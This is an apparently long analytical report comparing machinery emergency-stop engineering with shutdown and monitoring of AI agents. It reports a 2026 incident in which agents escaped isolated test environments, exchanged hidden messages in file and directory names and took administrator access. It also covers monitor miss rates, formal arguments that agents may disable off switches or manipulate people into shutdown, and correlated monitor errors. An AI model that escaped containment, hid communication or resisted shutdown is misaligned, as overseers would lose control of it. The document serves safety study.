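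In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives the company's end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would work without a human operator. For now, an automated monitor reads the models' written reasoning and pages staff if it finds something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

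The incident is a good argument for automatic stops, which would not have depended on one team alerting another. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and unauthorised messages between agents, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations only on 19 July.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitor was not running on those evaluations. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitoring better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well the monitor would detect something unfamiliar. Full automation would remove the 30-minute delay, but it would also remove the person who can recognise a false alarm. OpenAI gives no false alarm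 rate in its account.

The incident also shows how separation can fail. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environments, but agents inside them could reach a service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service. They also left each other messages there, first in files and later in directory names. By 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines, so they might by then have been able to control a stop in that cluster's manager.

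Supporters of software stops could reply that this separation was tested but never proven. By the logic of IEC 61508-3, the package service should have counted as safety software, because a fault in it could break the isolation. That seems right, but it leaves much more to prove. Proving separation is already demanding on one chip in a robot, and a data centre has many more shared services that the proof would have to cover.

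### When the monitor is itself a large model

A well-separated software stop still needs something to trigger it, just as a power switch does. Companies generally use another large model to watch AI agents, but engineers cannot analyse that model completely either, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby class systems whose guards depend on AI as "unassuredly guarded", however well they perform in tests.

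Test results give reason for caution. Axios reports figures from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks:

| Result over ten trials | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Caught every time | 8 |
| Caught in some trials | 12 |
| Never caught | 20 |

Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures are not comparable with diagnostic coverage, which concerns random faults. Newer monitors may also do better. But a monitor whose output varies for the same attack is very different from a feedback loop, which is either open or closed.

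An imperfect monitor can still be useful as one of several layers of protection. If it stops half of the dangerous actions, the next layer has to handle only the other half. That layer can be simple if the agent's task is narrow. For example, an agent that needs only three network addresses can run behind a filter that blocks all others, much as a drone can be confined to a block of airspace. The filter doesn't need to analyze what the agent is doing. An agent with administrator rights over a large system is harder to restrict this way, like a car in traffic, because many of the commands it needs for its work could also cause harm.

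Designers can also separate the monitor's assessment from the stop mechanism. The monitor might send a signal every few seconds, and a small verified program in the hypervisor would suspend the agent if the signal did not arrive. This applies the de-energise-to-stop principle in software. It would stop the agent if the monitor crashed, but not if the monitor kept running and misclassified its input.

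## The case for making the model itself accept a stop

A power switch and a stop in the hypervisor both act on the model from outside. Some researchers doubt that an outside stop can be the main safeguard for a very capable system, because the system might find a way to keep people from using the stop. They want to build systems that have no reason to resist being stopped.

### Why a system might resist

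*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no fear of death, because it will fail at the task if someone switches it off on the way. The same holds for almost any other goal.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies this reasoning to corrections. If programmers replace an agent's goal, the agent will probably achieve less of the old one. Judged by the old goal, it should therefore prevent the change, even if it understands that the programmers gave it that goal by mistake.

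Resistance could also come from training, without any such reasoning. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The "big red button" is too late* (2018), describe a reward-learning robot that someone has to bring indoors when it rains. The robot may learn to avoid outdoor tasks because they tend to end without a reward. It could also learn to keep people from interrupting it.

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault. When it changes itself or creates other agents, it preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down.

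Soares and colleagues argue that people may find a sufficiently capable system very difficult to correct without its cooperation. A system smarter than its designers might get around limits they thought were solid. Penalties for deception or for blocking the button don't solve this, because the agent still gains by finding a method the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

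### Why a reward for shutting down is not enough

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing its task, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button first. For 5 points' worth of effort, the agent can either disable the button or trick someone into pressing it. Its expected points are:

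| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Disables the button | Gets someone to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95 | −5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 200 | 150 | 95 | 195 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent disables the stop button. If it is too high, the agent gets itself shut down, possibly by doing something harmful enough to alarm people. The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward is close to the value of carrying on, and that value changes as the agent works.

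A technique called utility indifference continually adjusts the agent's reward so that it always expects the same reward from shutting down as from carrying on. Soares and colleagues proved that, in their simple model, such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up any reward to make a press more or less likely. They also found two serious faults in the version they studied.

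One problem is that the agent won't make any effort to keep the shutdown button working either. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't do any extra work to make the machinery obey the shutdown command. This is a large gap for an agent that administers its own computers and constantly starts new processes.

The other fault is that the agent acts as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Because the agent assumes the button won't be pressed, it calculates an expected value of 10 points and builds the arm.

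Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the problem was wide open. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby. Machine designers face the same difficulty, but they can usually define a single machine's safe state in advance.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a different approach. Their robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

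Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person allows the plan only if it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 4 points more than acting at once, because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacked.

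In general, if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes or the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the person is equally likely to misjudge a good plan and a bad one:

| How often the person decides wrongly | Value of waiting if the robot is 60% sure | Value of waiting if the robot is 95% sure |
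|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 9.5 |
| 1 time in 10 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 4 times in 10 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Value of acting at once, for comparison | 2 | 9 |

With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of the chance that the plan is bad. A robot that is 95% sure the plan is good should bypass anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err less often when more is at stake, but they reach a similar conclusion. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

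*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that has to estimate a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, but uncertainty does not guarantee this.

This is a much weaker property than machinery standards require of an emergency stop, which has to work even if pressing it is a mistake. The robot in the game accepts being switched off only as long as it expects the person to use the switch well. People most need to stop a robot that is confidently wrong, but that robot has the least reason to wait for their decision.

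Soares and colleagues had already argued that making an agent uncertain about its goals does not by itself solve the problem. They imagine an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being turned off by people who did not want it to drug anyone, because the programmers made their mistake in how they told it to learn what is good.

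### Whether the button comes too late

Arnold and Scheutz grant, for the sake of argument, that researchers can build a button that the system will not resist. They object that someone still has to notice the problem and press it. If the person waits until the system misbehaves, the damage may already have happened. To act earlier, the person needs a way to see what the system is about to do, which proposals for stop buttons usually leave out.

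In one example, a self-driving car keeps learning on the road and gradually stops recognising pedestrians waiting at intersections. It no longer slows down for them, so it arrives sooner on average. The car never resists a shutdown, and its passengers may see nothing wrong until it hits someone.

The argument is good, but it applies to any stop that waits for a command, including one that the system accepts willingly. Arnold and Scheutz also propose a testing layer between the hardware and the system's own software, rather than a system that is willing to be stopped. The layer would put the system into simulated situations without its knowledge, compare its decisions with fixed principles and shut it down if necessary. A stop button would then be "just one form of back-up". This proposal is closer to runtime assurance monitors than to corrigibility. It also depends on the system not recognising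 a simulation, and Arnold and Scheutz themselves cite Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and changed their behaviour.

### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer proposes a stop that nobody has to press. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and it does useful work only because it can't yet achieve that goal. Once it becomes capable enough, it shuts down. The idea is inspired by the safety valve on a boiler, which the pressure itself forces open.

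The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or isolated environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple off switch just outside it. Designers make the outer one as strong as they can. Any ability that would worry them should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the AI down when anyone visits it. An AI that gains such access, or learns to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, can then immediately achieve its goal of being shut down.

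Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It has four assumptions:

1. Any AI with dangerous abilities would have more than enough ability to leave the inner sandbox.
2. Before building a dangerous AI, developers will test a weaker one that can also leave it.
3. The weaker AI will leave immediately and press the switch.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

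If the assumptions hold, the developers would always stop before they reached a dangerous AI, but Conitzer acknowledges that nearly all the difficulty is in the assumptions. A sudden jump in ability breaks the second assumption. Training that taught the AI to complete every task could break the third, because the AI might put off the shutdown until it had finished its other work. The fourth fails if companies simply strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer presents the method as one tool among others.

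Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) contains an earlier version of the idea. They consider the objection from Soares and colleagues that a shutdown-seeking AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, as in the 200-point row above. They think the problem is not so serious, and note that an AI with access to its own off switch would press it.

The safety valve has an advantage over the off-switch game because it doesn't require people to judge the AI correctly or give up its benefits voluntarily. But it responds only to excess capability, so an agent of ordinary ability that deletes the wrong files would not trigger it.

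### Microsoft's draft code

Companies have begun to write acceptance of shutdown into the rules for their models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. A model would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, a rule meant to discourage it from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

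Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to hide their actions, a warning shot. Microsoft has drafted a 37-page code of conduct for AI models, which should guide development from 2027. It asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to train its models on the code afterwards, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

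Microsoft's rule is simpler than the off-switch game because it does not depend on how sure the model is or how well the person judges. But it is a specification, and nobody yet knows how reliably training on it will produce the required behaviour.

### The machinery engineer's reply

A machinery engineer would object that making the model itself accept a stop puts the stop inside the component whose failure it is meant to cover. If faulty training gives the model a harmful goal, the same training may also make it resist being stopped. This would be like wiring a press's emergency stop button to an input of the main controller.

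On this view, a model's willingness to stop reduces how often people need the outside stop but does not replace it. Suppose an agent does something that calls for a stop ten times a year, and it obeys the stop command nine times out of ten. With no other stop, it keeps running about once a year. Adding an outside stop that fails once in 1,000 uses reduces this to about once in 1,000 years. The outside stop alone would fail about once in 100 years, so the model's willingness to stop makes failures 10 times less frequent. A factor of 10 is also the most that IEC 61511 lets a process plant claim for an ordinary control system.

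Supporters of corrigibility can answer that this calculation treats the two failures as independent. A contactor is no more likely to weld because the controller is still commanding "run", but a capable agent that refuses to stop may also try to disable the outside stop. If it succeeds half the time, the two stops in the example fail together once every two years instead of once every 1,000 years. The outside stop's failure rate then depends on whether the model accepts a stop, so designers can't treat the model's acceptance as just one more layer.

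The engineer could propose putting the outside stop where the agent can't reach it. That would restore the lower figure for the logic and the power switching, but the agent could still influence the stop path's input, because a person has to decide to press the button, often based on what the agent reports about its own work. Soares and colleagues include manipulating the programmers among the ways an agent could avoid a shutdown, and a contactor doesn't protect against that. A corrigible agent would report its own mistakes and any fault it found in the stop.

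This is the best argument for working on the model itself, and it applies even to a perfectly isolated switch. But a developer can't use it to judge how far to trust a particular model. Conitzer warns that training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right goal during evaluation but does something else outside it. Under the machinery rule that a channel should not evaluate its own tests, an agent's report that its stop works would not count toward diagnostic coverage.

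## Whether redundant safeguards fail together

The earlier calculation for an agent with two stops is correct only if the stops fail independently. Engineers use the beta factor to account for shared failures in contactors. The best-known evidence on software is a 1980s experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Researchers have since repeated it with programs written by AI models.

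### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. But people may make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone.

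In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of the same program. The program checks radar echoes against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work among themselves. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version.

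Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of the 241 output values differed. They estimate that a million inputs correspond to about 20 years of real use.

The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together:

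| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some joint failures would happen by chance. If program *i* fails on a share *pᵢ* of the inputs and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If the programs fail independently, the probability P₁ that exactly one fails on a given input is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all the programs, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and pᵢ is the probability that program i fails. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, which predicts about 126 such inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count of 1,255 is 100.51 standard deviations above this prediction. Knight and Leveson's threshold for rejecting independence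 at the 99% level was 2.33 standard deviations.

Their counts also allow a rough comparison with the beta factor. On average, a program shared about 1.8% of its failures with any one other program, which is close to the 2% assumed in the tables in ISO 13849-1. But the share varied widely between pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Another program accounted for half of all failures and mostly failed alone, which lowers the average. A designer who picked two of these programs could have got a beta near zero or one of 100%, without knowing which.

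About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. One affected program failed 231 times from this mistake, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university does not explain the pattern.

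### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment, calling the programming process casual, the problem too small and the testing inadequate. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

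About five years after the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Faults and coincident failures are different. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, yet this common fault caused joint failures on only eight inputs. Conversely, faults in unrelated parts of two programs sometimes made both fail on the same input.

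The reply concedes that the programs were small but adds that UCLA's were too. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the interceptor. It was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms, which leaves programmers less room to differ. The best answer to the critics is a NASA study that one of them, John Kelly, worked on. It covered 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

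Another objection was that voting fails only if the failing programs give the same wrong answer, because the voter would detect differing answers. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer has also failed. The objection is weak for stop functions anyway, because a channel either stops the machine or does not, so two channels that both wrongly let it run always agree.

Redundancy still helped in the experiment. According to the reply, a majority of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for one program. That is an 18-fold improvement, but independent failures would have cut the figure to about one in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem, so reliability calculations that assume independence may be far too optimistic.

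### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the interceptor specification to AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. The two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs, so the comparison is approximate:

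| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The AI-written programs failed about half as often as the students' programs, but groups of three AI-written programs failed about three times as often as groups of three student programs. Among the 21 programs that failed, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three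 programming languages and with several companies' tools. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so using only Codex would have avoided the mistake, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from twelve mostly older language models on 224 programming problems. Taking the majority vote of three programs gave 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent. This fell to 27% when the same model wrote all three. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, which is a concern because safety software mostly has to work in unusual situations.

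### Shared errors between language models

When one model monitors another, shared errors of judgement matter as much as shared programming faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
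| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Errors also correlated when 20 models rated how well job applicants matched vacancies. Coming from the same company raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. Even models from different companies made more similar errors if both were accurate. Some models with no known link also make nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

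Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. The measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them if they were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. A κ of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 means they agree completely. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

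Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study does not establish why, and all the questions were multiple choice.

Results from 2026 mostly suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of older models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted.

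Comparing models two at a time also understates how often they all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model based on every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models fail together. A designer with three AI monitors therefore has to measure how often all three fail together.

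### A monitor from the same family as the agent

If a company uses one version of a model as its agent and another version as the monitor, the monitor may share the agent's belief that a harmful command is safe. Studies of models that grade other models' answers provide fairly direct evidence of this. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores a judge gave to models and how similar those models were to the judge. The correlation was weaker, but still significant, after they controlled for accuracy.

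Using a monitor from another company may do little to prevent shared failures. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports no distinguishable effect of family among 15 small models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42 as judges, and Google's Gemini models had 0.40 with each other. But the correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07.

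The effect of these correlations on an agent and its monitor is easy to calculate. If the agent is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the monitor in a share *q*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both are wrong in this share:

pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The table assumes the agent is wrong in 10% of cases. The error rates are invented, and the nonzero correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

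| Monitor | Monitor wrong | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the agent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Another company, similar ability | 10% | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Open-weight model, less accurate | 20% | 0.07 | 2.8% |

On these figures, the less accurate monitor is the better choice unless it is wrong in more than about a third of cases. But the correlations come from judges choosing the better of two answers, so they may not hold for monitors checking commands. Checking a command can be easier than choosing one, and a model given different instructions as a monitor may notice a mistake it would make as an agent. The table is therefore not enough to choose a monitor, but it does show that accuracy alone is a poor basis for the choice.

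Backing up an AI model with a different kind of mechanism reduces the risk that both fail together more than backing it up with a different model. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is feasible to establish only modest confidence that two AI perception systems fail independently, so they rely on a conventionally engineered backup for the safety guarantee. For an AI agent, the backup could be a network filter.

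### The common cause checklist applied to AI

Most entries in the ISO 13849-1 checklist can be tried on two AI safeguards:

| Measure | Counterpart for AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| Separation | Yes: separate computers, accounts, networks and power supplies |
| Diversity | Partly: a simple filter differs from a model, but two leading models may differ in little more than name |
| Competence of the designers | Yes for the engineers, but not for a model that writes the code |
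| Analysis of possible failures | Yes for the hardware and ordinary software, but not for the model itself |
| Protection against interference and overload | Yes for the hardware, but not for misleading text that both models read |

Separation carries over best, because an assessor can check which accounts and networks two safeguards share without understanding either model. Diversity is the most doubtful entry, because the measured correlations between leading models do not justify full points for using two vendors, though a company could easily claim them. Even a different type of AI may not be enough, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a separate class of models built for making decisions.

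Training in common cause failure still makes sense for the people who design the safeguards. A model's ability to recite the theory, however, is not evidence that it will avoid such failures in its own code. Failure analysis is also limited, because engineers cannot list every text that both models would misread.

### Safeguards written by the model they control

An AI model may write the program that is supposed to stop it, whereas a press controller has no part in designing its own contactors. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. That figure covers all of the company's code, so it does not show how much of the monitoring or shutdown software Claude wrote. But a company where a model writes that much of the code would have to make a deliberate exception to keep the model from writing its own monitoring and shutdown software.

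If the same model writes the shutdown program, writes its test and monitors the result, a single mistake can defeat all three safeguards. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that an agent has stopped once its main process has ended, when jobs that the agent started on other computers are still running. The shutdown program will end only the main process, the test will check only that process, and the monitor will report a successful stop. A model might also weaken the code on purpose.

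Testing is a weak defence against such errors. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs. Shared oversights seem even more likely if one model writes both the program and the tests.

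Nogueira and colleagues found that asking the model for unconventional solutions had a negligible effect on whether programs failed on the same inputs. According to Hauke and colleagues, the machinery rules let designers develop the software for a PL e stop under the less strict requirements for PL d if its two channels run sufficiently different programs. These should differ in code, design and even specification. Two programs by one model could look different enough to qualify and still contain the same mistake.

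Dividing the work gives some protection. For PL e software, Hauke and colleagues suggest that the project manager, rather than the programmers, may have to write the specification, and that someone more independent, such as the head of hardware engineering, may have to join the review. For an AI stop path, people could write the specification and the acceptance tests, even if a model writes the code. The company should also record which model wrote each part, because otherwise nobody can look for this shared cause later.

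### Why no beta factor exists for AI safeguards

If two safeguards fail rarely and equally often, the correlation between their failures roughly equals beta. A correlation of 0.42 would therefore mean a beta of about 42%, compared with 2% in ISO 13849-1. At 42%, adding the second safeguard would make a complete failure at most 2.4 times rarer.

But that is not a usable beta for AI safeguards, because it comes from benchmark errors, which are neither rare nor dangerous. Kim and colleagues' 60% is even less suitable. It measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while beta measures how often both are wrong when one is. A measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer because it counts every case in which at least one model is wrong, but it also uses exam questions.

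Beta is also useful only if it stays reasonably stable from one application to the next. The failures of two contactors depend on heat, vibration and current, which change little between factories. But how often two AI models fail together depends on the tasks they are given, and can change with a new version of either model. A beta estimated for an agent that books travel may therefore be useless for one that administers servers.

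Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that software failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need, because there would be too few failures to observe. Today's AI monitors fail often enough that a shortage of failures is not yet the main obstacle. It is harder to collect dangerous cases that resemble those in real use.

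To show with 95% confidence that beta is below 2%, testers would need about 150 failures of one safeguard with the other working every time, and more if both failed together even once. If the first safeguard misses one dangerous action in 100, collecting 150 failures would take about 15,000 dangerous actions. Simulations could supply that many, but 15,000 variations on a few scenarios would prove little, because the failures might all have the same cause.

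Companies could also collect such data from agents in real use. Each safeguard would have to evaluate every action, even those another safeguard had already blocked, to show whether it would have blocked them too. People would have to check a sample of the actions that every safeguard allowed, because a failure shared by all of them raises no alarm. The records would have to include the version of each model, the cause of each failure and the author of the code, and come from enough companies to show whether the result holds outside one of them.

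## Whether a stop holds against a system that can act on it

Failure rates, including beta factors, describe faults whose timing does not depend on the harm they would cause. For example, a contactor is no more likely to weld when an operator's hand is under the ram. An attacker can choose which fault to cause and when, and so could an AI agent with a reason to keep running.

### Why the probabilities no longer multiply

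Suppose an agent has two safeguards, and each fails on one in 1,000 of the occasions when people need it. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one occasion in a million. Now suppose that on some occasions an actor is trying to defeat both safeguards, and succeeds half the time. The chance that both fail is then:

P = (1 − a) × p² + a × s

Here p is the chance that one safeguard fails by itself, a is the share of occasions on which someone or something is trying to defeat the safeguards, and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds. In the table, p = 1/1,000 and s = 1/2, and s is assumed to be the same for three safeguards as for two.

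| Occasions with an actor | Two safeguards fail together, per million | Three safeguards fail together, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 501 | 500 |
| 1 in 10 | about 50,000 | about 50,000 |

The third safeguard makes a complete failure from faults 1,000 times rarer, but it adds almost no protection against an actor who can reach all three safeguards. It helps against an actor only if it lowers s, for example because the actor has no access to it.

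The records of the individual safeguards would barely show the problem. If an actor is present on one occasion in 1,000, each safeguard fails about 1.5 times in 1,000 instead of once. An engineer who measured both rates and multiplied them would expect about two joint failures per million occasions, but the true figure is 501 per million. In this example, the actor causes more joint failures than chance does if it is present on more than one occasion in 500,000.

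Diagnostic coverage has the same weakness, because it weights each failure by how often it happens by chance. Someone who knows which failures the tests miss can cause one of those every time, so even 99% coverage may provide almost no protection against that person.

EN 50742, a draft European standard from CENELEC on protecting machinery against corruption, states that nobody can predict the probability that someone will maliciously use a weakness. Under the draft, designers therefore assess only what an attack would do to the safety functions. The value of *a* in the formula remains unknown, but a designer can still estimate *s*, because it depends on the machine and on what the attacker can reach.

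### The Triton case

A petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia faced this problem in 2017, when attackers reached its safety shutdown controllers. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* describes the malware, known as Triton, as the first to target a safety instrumented system directly.

The safety system had its own controllers, but according to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*, the plant's ordinary control system was "in some manner integrated" with it, and the attackers came in through that connection. They also reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The plant was therefore somewhere below "air-gapped" on the 61508 Association's scale.

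The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises a June 2021 indictment alleging that an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and unnamed accomplices designed the malware to keep the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety controllers automatically shut the plant down twice. The group then researched similar US refineries and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers. These are allegations, but the FBI has also attributed the attack to the institute. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (March 2022) warned that the group was still a threat.

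A check designed for faults exposed the attack. Automation World links the shutdown to a comparison of application code between the controllers' redundant units. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) also traces the shutdown to a failed validation of the code, and says it led to the investigation that found the malware. The controllers detected a discrepancy and went to the safe state, as they would have after a memory error, but they had no means of recognising an attack.

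Chemical Processing concludes from the investigators' reports that the attackers did not mean to cause the shutdown. The fault detection worked because it covered a mistake they made, and a designer can't count on the next attackers to make the same one. A manual stop button that acts directly on the valves, which IEC 61511 normally requires, would have bypassed the affected controllers. But an operator has to see a reason to press it, and the malware was allegedly designed to make an unsafe plant look normal.

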